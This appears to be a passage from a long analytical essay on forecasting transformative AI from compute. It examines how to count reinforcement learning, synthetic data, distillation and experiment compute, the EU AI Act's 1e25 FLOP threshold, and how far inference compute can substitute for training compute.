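The assumption is weakest for the evolution anchor. Cotra's figure of 1e25 FLOP per second covers only the animals' nervous systems. Simulating the environment with 1e12 FLOP per second for every 100 square metres of the Earth's surface would add about 5e24, which would raise the total by only about half. But if each of the 1e21 creatures needed 1e11 FLOP per second to simulate its surroundings in detail, the total would rise by seven orders of magnitude. Nobody knows how much detail evolution requires, so the anchor is a less secure upper bound than it looks.

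For current coding agents, a FLOP total can leave out large training costs. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Cursor as saying that training an earlier model required hundreds of thousands of isolated coding environments running at once. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes the extra cost of starting and running these environments. Much of the work in them consists of copying files, installing software and running tests, which ordinary processors do with few floating-point operations. A FLOP total can also leave out the time that expensive AI chips spend idle while a test finishes. This part of Cotra's assumption should be replaced with an explicit cost in money, at least for models that learn by using computers.

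### Synthetic data and teachers

Generating training data with an earlier model usually takes little compute. If each of the 600,000 or so reasoning samples for R1 had 20,000 tokens, and DeepSeek had generated ten for every one it kept, the total would be about 9e21 FLOP, or 0.3% of pretraining compute. Generation is also getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index of AI ability falls about 73-fold a year.

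Synthetic data can matter to a forecast even when generating it takes little compute. Ruiloba Portilla discusses a loop, described earlier by Ord, in which a model reasons at length to produce better answers than it would give quickly, and developers train its successor on those answers. The successor starts at that higher level and can produce still better data. The compute used to generate the answers would otherwise count as inference, but in this loop it becomes training compute. A forecaster who ignores it would attribute the successor's abilities to the successor's own small training run. Ruiloba Portilla finds the conditions for such a loop in place but cannot tell from public data whether any laboratory is running one.

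Creating tasks takes computation too. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for its predecessor. In one method, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild the feature so that the original tests pass. The agent's computation should count as training compute for the same reason that rollouts do.

The most consequential choice is whether to count the teacher's compute when a model is distilled. Suppose a company spends 1e26 FLOP training a teacher, then trains a student on its output for 1e24 FLOP, and the student is nearly as good. Counting only the student suggests that this level of ability requires 1e24 FLOP. That is correct for a developer who already has access to the teacher, but nobody could have built the student before the teacher. The teacher's compute therefore belongs in a forecast of when the first transformative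 model will arrive, but not in a forecast of how soon others could copy it.

Some distillation needs no separate teacher. During Composer 2.5's training, Cursor inserted a hint at the point where a rollout had gone wrong and trained the model to respond as it would have with the hint. This takes some extra processing but no second training run. When a developer trains a dozen specialist models and merges them, as some did in 2026, the training of every specialist counts, but the training of their shared base model counts only once.

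### Experiments that never ship

AI companies spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, the latter two both Chinese companies. The rest includes small-scale trials, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use hardware less efficiently.

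At these ratios, a company's whole research computing bill is four to ten times the cost of its final runs. Multiplying the training requirement by that factor would still be a mistake, because experiments help produce better algorithms, which Cotra already counts as a separate trend. The cost of experiments belongs in the forecast's estimate of what a project can afford, which leaves it out. Cotra allows one run to cost up to 1% of GDP. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, a project with a run that expensive would need about 10% of GDP for research computing. Either spending on experiments will have to grow more slowly than spending on final runs, or the 1% ceiling is too high.

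A company that follows others can skip some experiments by learning what worked for them. MiniMax's higher ratio fits this explanation, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

### The European Commission's rule

Regulators have had to settle these questions too. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. Providers of models in this category have extra duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the total. They are not legally binding, but they set out how the Commission will apply the law.

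Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, particularly any that directly contributes to parameter updates. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, even data that developers discard. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation used to generate all 100. The guidelines allow an error of 30% and count every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision.

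The annex on counting does not mention rollouts, but they closely resemble private synthetic data, so it is most naturally read as including them, even the discarded ones. Counting them can decide a model's legal status. If the hypothetical model above had seen only 10 trillion tokens in pretraining, it would have used 6e24 FLOP, well under the 1e25 threshold, but reinforcement learning would take it past the threshold after 400 million rollouts. The Commission treats all of a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so the provider has to keep counting after release.

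Other items are less clear. Providers may leave out the compute used to train a reward model, but the guidelines do not address the compute used to run one to grade rollouts, which appears to count under the general rule. The guidelines also do not mention environments, and their suggested estimation methods, which rely on chip usage or the number of passes through the network, would miss most of the compute that environments use.

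The rule also excludes public synthetic data, evaluations, and experiments that help only through what people learn from them. It excludes the training of a teacher used in distillation too, and this exclusion is the furthest from what a forecaster needs. The student in the earlier example would count as a little over 1e24 FLOP, although its abilities depended on a run a hundred times larger. The exclusion is practical for a regulator because a company may not know how much computation went into somebody else's teacher. The Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its total computation.

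The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. In April of that year, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed a different rule. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the proposal would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and set a separate limit of 1e23 FLOP for post-training. Separate limits would catch a developer who took an existing model and added a large amount of reinforcement learning. They would also make the boundary between the stages legally important. Developers can easily blur that boundary, as Cursor's combined figure for "additional training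 and RL" shows.

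## How much capability does more reinforcement learning compute buy?

In October 2025 Ord argued that a FLOP of reinforcement learning does not add the same amount of ability as a FLOP of pretraining. He estimated that developers would need about a million times more reinforcement learning compute for a gain like the one between two GPT generations, which took about a hundred times more pretraining compute. A forecaster who adds both kinds of compute into one FLOP total assumes that they are equally effective.

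### From two charts to a factor of 10,000

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. One showed accuracy rising with reinforcement learning compute, the other with inference compute. Both had logarithmic horizontal axes that covered a factor of about 100. Ord estimated from the charts that 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

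To compare the two gains, it helps to convert accuracy into odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 20% the odds are 1 to 4 and at 80% they are 4 to 1, so the inference gain multiplied the odds by 16. Going from 33% to 66% moves them from about 1 to 2 to about 2 to 1, which multiplies them by only 4. Reinforcement learning would have to multiply the odds by 4 twice to match the inference gain, and each time would take another factor of 100:

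**ln 16 / ln 4 = 2, so the full jump takes 100² = 10,000 times the compute**

Measured in percentage points, the answer is a little over 4,000, so the choice of scale matters little. The same relation holds for smaller increases, so ten times more reinforcement learning compute raises capability about as much as √10 (roughly three) times more inference compute.

Ord then checked whether the pattern extends beyond o1. For inference, he found that 100 times as much compute gave a similar rise from 20% to 80% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles, though some combinations of model and test level off early or improve more slowly. For reinforcement learning, he used a chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, in which accuracy on another version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% as training compute increases 10,000-fold. On the odds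 scale, this is slightly steeper than the o1 curve, and it implies that going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,500 times as much training compute.

His other checks compare whole models. o3, trained with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults. That fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but OpenAI has not published the figure, so this comparison barely tests the rule. Successive models also differ in ways other than reinforcement learning.

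### From 10,000 to a million

For the comparison with pretraining, Ord adds one more link. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, estimated that it takes about 1,000 times more inference to match 100 times more training. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the model before. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, the chain is:

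**100 × pretraining ≈ 1,000 × inference ≈ 1,000² = 1,000,000 × reinforcement learning**

Ord calls this an educated guess, and small changes to the links change the result a lot. With the percentage-point reading of the o1 charts, it falls from a million to about 250,000.

Even at this rate, reinforcement learning was cheap at first. Ord estimates that by late 2025 developers had scaled it up about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and by his conversion this gained them roughly a GPT generation. Another million-fold increase would start from a much larger base. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, and Ord calculates that a million times more compute would mean replacing each GPU with five 200,000-GPU data centres and using five years of the world's electricity.

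Ord therefore expected cheap gains from reinforcement learning to end soon. In his October essay, he allowed for one more jump beyond GPT-5 from a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. In the November 2025 revision, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for "another jump or two" from a 10- or 100-fold increase.

### Better reasoning or longer reasoning?

The slopes describe the gains from further reinforcement learning. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord asked where the first gains came from. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base model. For each of three tests, he plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a trend line. The gap between the base model's score and that line, at the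 number of tokens the base model wrote, is the gain from better reasoning. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

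Two Epoch AI researchers had earlier used the same data to suggest that training and longer output contributed equally to the gain. They measured the effect of training by switching off the reasoning model's thinking. But the model still wrote about twice as much as the base model, so part of the gain they credited to training came from longer output.

Ord's split depends on the assumption about the base model and on straight trend lines, which cannot hold near 0% or 100%. Longer reasoning still had the larger share when he used curved lines. A bigger problem is that the two gains are not independent, because the base model could not have used chains of thought 30 times as long without the training. The table is therefore better evidence of when developers pay for an improvement than of what caused it. If most of the improvement comes only with longer answers, developers pay again each time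 someone uses the model.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI responded in February 2026, agreeing that for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, adding inference often looks more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. But it advised taking the factor of 10,000 "with a grain of salt", because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, the charts have few data points, and better algorithms can change the slope.

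Ord's November revision includes a version of the o1 charts with relative compute marked on the axes, which confirms that both charts cover a factor of 100. The absolute amounts of compute are still unknown, but this is the least important limitation because the slope does not depend on them. The shortage of data is more serious, since all the training curves come from one company, one competition and two models.

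The objection about algorithms could change the conclusion most. Epoch AI pointed to an experiment in which a newer training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the standard algorithm, though the experiment used much less compute than o1 or o3. If OpenAI's slope doubled, reinforcement learning would need 100 times more compute to go from 20% to 80%, instead of 10,000 times more, and the million-fold estimate would fall to a thousand-fold. Epoch AI thought some improvement was likely, because OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, and developers have since built better and more varied training tasks.

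It also noted that reinforcement learning lets a model do some tasks that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference. No exchange rate exists for those tasks, and a comparison based on AIME, which o1 could partly solve from the start, misses this benefit.

### A curve with a ceiling

The experiment Epoch AI cited is the largest public study of the question. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of these problems and, every 100 training steps, had the model attempt each one 16 times. To the average success rate they fitted a curve:

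**R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)**

Here C is the compute spent so far, R₀ the starting score and A the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. For the team's final recipe, ScaleRL, the fit gave a ceiling of 0.61, a C_mid of 2,542 GPU-hours and a B of 1.92. With these values, the model has made 93% of its possible gain at four times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, so another tenfold increase in compute would add almost nothing.

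The curve predicted long runs well. In the largest run, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the results up to 100,000 followed its prediction closely. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse. When fitted to the same first half, it predicted an eventual score of 100%, but the run levelled off near 65%.

Some choices changed the ceiling, while others mainly changed how fast the model approached it. Calculating the final layer's outputs at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe. Replacing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into updates, also raised it substantially. So did the three changes below, though the first two of these slowed early progress.

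| Run | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Longer rollouts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout, 17 billion active parameters) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

The larger model surpassed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The method of averaging the loss across tokens and rollouts, the normalisation of advantages, the order and selection of problems, and penalties for long answers mostly affected how fast the model learned. Letting the model generate new rollouts while training continued also sped up learning and only slightly affected the performance ceiling.

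This division isn't strict, because a choice that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe can barely affect that of a good one. When the team reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each, nearly all the ceilings stayed within the 0.02 margin of error. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped the larger one.

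The study supports both sides of the dispute. It shows that the return on reinforcement learning depends heavily on the training recipe, as Epoch AI said, and that short runs can mislead, because methods that lead early may level off at lower performance. But it also shows returns running out within a couple of orders of magnitude of compute when the model and the problems stay the same. Khatri and colleagues state that condition beside their formula, so the ceiling they measured doesn't carry over to a developer who starts from a better model or adds harder problems.

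Ord's straight line on the odds scale is a special case of the same formula, with a floor of 0, a ceiling of 1 and a B of about 0.3. ScaleRL's B is much higher, but it describes a rise over a shorter range, on problems like those the model was practising repeatedly, so it does not mean that ScaleRL's compute was six times as productive. The higher B does make OpenAI's curve look unusual, because that curve kept rising over four orders of magnitude of compute. OpenAI may have improved its model or its training problems along the way, but the published charts do not show whether it did.

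### Straight lines and plateaus

Many developers report that scores rise by a constant amount for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, with no sign of a ceiling. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company sees this on a wide variety of tasks, not only mathematics contests, and that pretraining scales the same way. Patel had pointed out that no scaling law for reinforcement learning was publicly known, and Amodei did not say how large the gain from each tenfold increase is. His account is therefore compatible with Ord's, which also has steady gains per tenfold increase, and the two may disagree only about the size of those gains.

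A straight line and a curve with a ceiling can also be hard to tell apart. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both to the first 200 steps of two training runs and found that they matched the data almost equally well. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics tests but less so for coding and planning tests. They also showed mathematically that, in a simplified model of training, both shapes approximate the same process over a limited range. Steady gains so far are therefore weak evidence about what another tenfold increase in compute would bring.

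Whether gains from more compute can be extrapolated also depends on how performance is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents in two video games. A rating based on which agent did better in each game rose steadily with compute and could be extrapolated by a factor of 100, but the raw game score could not.

### Returns depend on the model underneath

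In Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the failure rate on mathematics problems fell as a power law in reinforcement learning compute. The team trained 63 models based on the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that larger ones learned more from each FLOP:

**k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)**

N is the number of parameters and k is the steepness of the power law. K_max is the limit that k approaches as N grows, and N₀ is the number of parameters at which k reaches half that limit. The advantage of size therefore shrinks as models grow. Beyond 32 billion parameters it was so small that the 32-billion-parameter model at first beat the 72-billion-parameter one for the same compute. The same functional form also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models. Training on mathematics barely improved performance in programming or science,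 and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. Reinforcement learning compute thus improved ability in one subject, whereas Cotra's forecast requires a model useful across the economy.

More pretraining also makes reinforcement learning more productive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes chess-playing language models of up to a billion parameters, trained with many combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning compute. How well a model predicted human games after pretraining was a very good guide to its puzzle score after reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

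Reinforcement learning raised the share of puzzles the models solved on the first attempt, but for all except the smallest models it barely changed the share they solved at least once in 16 attempts. Extra pretraining often raised that second share more than reinforcement learning did. A single conversion rate between pretraining FLOP and reinforcement learning FLOP would hide this difference.

Even within reinforcement learning, equal amounts of compute can produce different gains. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide a fixed number of rollouts. With small budgets, generating few rollouts per problem and updating the model often worked best. With larger budgets, the best number of rollouts per problem rose and then levelled off, at 512 in one set of experiments. The extra rollouts made the model more consistent on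 easy problems and helped it find rare solutions on hard ones.

### What equal weights do to a forecast

Ord's chain gives a way to weight each kind of compute. If a million times more reinforcement learning is worth 100 times more pretraining, then ten times more is worth about 2.2 times more pretraining (the cube root of ten). A plain FLOP total understates that gain when reinforcement learning is a small part of training compute, because the total barely changes, and overstates it when reinforcement learning compute is close to pretraining compute. The two methods agree when reinforcement learning starts at about 15% of pretraining compute.

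If better algorithms have doubled the slope, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute gives the same gain as 4.6 times more pretraining compute, and the break-even point rises to about 68%. If Amodei's "same scaling" means that each tenfold increase gives the same gain as in pretraining, simply adding reinforcement learning and pretraining compute together understates the contribution of reinforcement learning at every stage.

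If the gains from each stage simply add up, the weights also imply a best way to divide training compute. The best share for reinforcement learning is a quarter using Ord's figures, or 40% if the slope is doubled. The scaling law fitted to the chess models gives a share between about 20% and 28% for models of 50 to 680 million parameters. The agreement may be a coincidence, but it suggests that reinforcement learning should get a large share of the compute even with Ord's pessimistic slope.

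Weighting pretraining and reinforcement learning compute equally causes only a small error for Cotra's anchors, as long as developers expand both stages. On Ord's figures, a run that divides its compute evenly between the two is as good as an ideally divided run about 12% smaller. A run that uses 90% of its compute for reinforcement learning is as good as an ideally divided run about a third of its size. That loss, half an order of magnitude, is still small compared with the range of the anchors.

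The error becomes large if only reinforcement learning grows. If reinforcement learning starts with as much compute as pretraining and then grows a million-fold, total FLOP rises by 5.7 orders of magnitude, but on Ord's figures the model improves only as much as it would from two orders of magnitude more pretraining. If there is a ceiling like ScaleRL's, the extra compute could add almost no progress until the developer improved the base model or the training problems. Ord expected progress from training compute to fade, which depends on his premise that pretraining had stalled as well as on his slope. Amodei disputed that premise in the same interview, saying that pretraining was still bringing gains.

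## How much training compute can inference compute replace?

Ord's argument about reinforcement learning treated 1,000 times more inference compute as worth 100 times more training compute. This conversion also directly affects Cotra's forecast. If a model with less training can do equally well by using more inference compute on each task, the training compute she estimates for a transformative model is only one of many combinations of training and inference compute that would be enough.

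### From a threshold to a curve

Choose a test and a score on it, such as 70%. On a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales, mark every combination that reaches the score. The marks form an equal-capability curve. Its middle stretch slopes downwards in roughly a straight line, so a developer can divide training compute by one factor and make up for it by multiplying inference compute by another. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the points on this stretch as

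**(10^(−βt) × T, 10^(αt) × I)**

T and I are the training and inference compute at a starting point, and t is how far the developer moves along the curve. Cutting training compute by β orders of magnitude takes α orders of magnitude more inference compute, so the exchange rate is α/β. A training run ten times smaller needs ten times the inference compute per task at a rate of 1, and a hundred times at a rate of 2.

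The curve slopes only between two limits. A model with too little training can't reach the score however much inference compute it uses, so the curve turns vertical at some minimum of training compute. Even a very well-trained model has to read the question and write an answer, so the curve turns flat at some minimum of inference compute. The curve is therefore shaped like an L with a slope in place of its corner. According to Epoch AI, the slope often covers a few orders of magnitude.

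A training threshold therefore becomes a set of pairs of training and inference compute. At an exchange rate of 1, 1e25 FLOP of training with a given inference budget is equivalent to 1e24 FLOP with ten times that budget, as long as more inference can still make up for less training. The trade-off differs from test to test, so a pair that is enough for school mathematics may not be enough for research.

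### From board games to language models

Jones (2021) made the first careful measurement of this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained agents with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. An agent trained with ten times more compute needed about 15 times less search to play equally well, an exchange rate of 1.2. The savings ended when the search was down to a single position and the network chose its move without looking ahead.

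Jones suggested that inference compute can replace training compute because search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions an agent might meet. Even a well-trained network can benefit greatly from search. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, was far stronger with search than without it. But games have fixed rules and a definite winner, so the rate of exchange measured in Hex may not apply to language models.

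In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI compared several techniques, including some for language models. The table gives the largest swap they estimated for each, in orders of magnitude, and the average exchange rate it implies.

| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Removing parameters from a model (pruning) | about 1 | about 1 | 1 |
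| Tree search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Repeated attempts, answers expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated attempts, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 2 |

As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of one kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than one of the other. A developer can often combine techniques to extend the range. They gave no figure for chain of thought, which in 2023 users mostly either asked for or did not. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord took this work and Jones's to mean that ten times more inference is often worth 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude of pretraining. At that rate, 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of inference replace one of pretraining. His later conversion, 1,000 times more inference for 100 times more pretraining, implies 1.5.

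Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked when a small model with more inference beats a larger one for the same total compute. They compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters, on 500 competition mathematics problems. The small model could revise its answers or search with the help of a trained verifier, while the large one answered once. If both models see the same pretraining data, the small one saves compute in training, and it can use what it saves to generate more tokens. For a model M times smaller, the total comes out equal when it generates this many times more tokens:

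**M + 3 × (D_pretrain / D_inference) × (M − 1)**

D_pretrain is the number of tokens used in pretraining, and D_inference is the total number of tokens the large model generates while it is in use. The formula includes a factor of 3 because training on a token takes three times as much computation as generating one. Setting M to 14 gives the small model's allowance at the three levels of use the researchers considered.

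| Tokens in use relative to pretraining | Small model's tokens per question, relative to the large model | Small model's FLOP per question, relative to the large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times | 18 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times | 4.5 times |
| 22 | 16 times | 1.1 times |

On easy questions, the small model could outperform the large one even with the smallest inference allowance, when it used hardly more FLOP per question. On the hardest questions, extra inference helped very little, and the large model usually did better. The comparison favours the small model in some ways, because the large one got no extra inference. It also leaves out the computation used to sort the questions by difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts at each. Even so, no single ratio between inference compute and the training compute it could replace held across the mathematics problems.

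The inference compute needed to reach a given score also depends on how the developer divides training compute between parameters and data, so two models with the same training total can need quite different amounts. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination of parameters P, training tokens D and attempts k, with fixed limits on training compute (6PD) and inference compute (2Pk). With 140 billion FLOP of inference for each token of the answer, a 70-billion-parameter model can make one attempt and a 1-billion-parameter model can make 70. The best models were much smaller, and trained on much more text, than the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends. The team trained models of this kind and confirmed that they did better, though all had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple.

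### Why checkable answers allow larger swaps

Roberts and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, which is useful in practice only if someone can identify the correct attempt. Suppose a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts. With a perfect checker, its chance of solving the problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. It needs 69 attempts for an even chance if p is 1%, and 693 if p is 0.1%. Ten times as many attempts can therefore replace a training run that would have raised p tenfold. This works even when p is very small, as long as p is not zero and there is enough money to run the attempts.

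An imperfect checker ends the swap much sooner. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and the model keeps trying until the checker accepts something. The chance that the accepted answer is correct is

**p / (p + f(1 − p))**

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so more inference cannot make the accepted answer more likely to be correct. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, the accepted answer is correct 92% of the time when p is 10%, but only 9% of the time when p is 0.1%. Voting needs no checker, but it fails whenever one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

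*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different mathematical model. Extra inference compute is a better investment than extra training compute if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

The largest substitution of inference compute for training compute on record is also in mathematics. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, using a search guided by a reward model that scores each step of a solution. If both models had trained on the same amount of text, the smaller one would have used 2.6 orders of magnitude less training compute. But the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the reward model, and the best search method varied with the model, the reward model and the difficulty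 of the problem.

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that when checking answers takes little compute, extra inference can replace three orders of magnitude of training compute instead of one. Each order of magnitude replaced then requires 2 orders of magnitude more inference compute, up from 1.45. They expected few economically important tasks to be this easy to check, with hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

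### An estimate from reasoning models

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla estimated the exchange rate from public results, including those of reasoning models. He combined Epoch AI's figures for training compute with token counts and scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The scores came from four tests, which were GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, a test of reasoning over long documents, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. He grouped the runs by training compute into bands half an order of magnitude wide, from 1e22 to 1e27 FLOP. Within each band, he sorted the runs into eight groups by token count and averaged the ten best scores. Models with more training compute generally scored higher with the same number of tokens.

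To estimate the exchange rate between training and inference compute, Ruiloba Portilla looked at how many tokens each training band needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. One band needed 1.6 million tokens, and a band with ten times the training compute needed 111,300. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the two numbers differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

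This is still a ratio of tokens. FLOP per token are roughly proportional to a model's active parameters, so converting it to a ratio of FLOP depends on how much of the tenfold difference in training compute comes from model size and how much from data.

| Assumption about the run with ten times the training compute | Active parameters | Extra inference FLOP for the smaller run | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
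| Only the data grow | Same | 14 times | 1.2 |
| Size grows as between OpenAI's two gpt-oss models | 1.4 times | 10 times | 1.0 |
| Size and data grow equally | 3.2 times | 4.5 times | 0.7 |
| Only the size grows | 10 times | 1.4 times | 0.2 |

The third assumption is the standard rule for getting the most from a pretraining budget. The second assumption comes from two real models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger took nine times as much training compute but has only 5.1 billion active parameters, compared with the smaller model's 3.6 billion. The GPQA result therefore fits an exchange rate of 0.7 to 1.0 in FLOP better than 1.4, though counting attention would raise the rate somewhat. At a rate of 1, Ord's chain would equate 100 times more pretraining with 10,000 times more reinforcement learning instead of a million times more.

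The estimate is imprecise. Each band is half an order of magnitude wide, so models in the two bands could differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the token-based rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3. The estimate also depends on one score on one test, and for most closed models the training compute is itself estimated. Newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, so if the band with more training compute contains newer models, some of its advantage comes from better methods.

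Results from the two gpt-oss models also show that the amount of training compute that inference compute can replace varies between tasks. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on the harder tests, though each estimate of the gain from extra tokens comes from only two settings of reasoning effort.

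Ruiloba Portilla's comparison suggests that inference replaces training least effectively on harder and longer tasks, although he concludes the opposite. If the larger model gains more from each extra token, the smaller one falls further behind as both work longer, so on those tasks extra inference is a poor replacement for training. This fits what Snell and colleagues found on hard mathematics problems.

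### Where more inference stops helping

In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the scores of models from each half-year level off beyond some number of tokens. The number of tokens at the highest score has mostly grown over time. But these plateaus come from comparing different models, each with its own typical answer length, and a model that writes a lot may simply be weaker. His data also leave out repeated attempts.

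*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern across 19 models that each wrote a single chain of thought. Accuracy rises steeply with inference compute and then flattens, below 1e16 FLOP on the easier mathematics tests and at much higher compute on AIME 2025 and GPQA. The paper concludes that extra inference compute cannot solve problems beyond a model's ability, though it did not test whether search or repeated attempts could.

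Better evidence comes from giving the same model different budgets. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, did this at the UK AI Security Institute with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They let each model submit many answers to a task and replaced earlier parts of its work with a summary when the text became too long. The table compares the budget evaluators usually allow with this study's much larger one. The gain per tenfold increase in budget follows from the other figures.

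| Test | Token budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Mostly newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | A few |
| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | 7.3 to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | Some |
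| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |

McFadyen and colleagues say that models have little left to gain on either software test beyond the usual budgets. This is misleading for TerminalBench, because its budget grew by less than 50%. The gain per tenfold increase in budget was close to that on FrontierMath, although extrapolating from so small an increase is risky. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain, since it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

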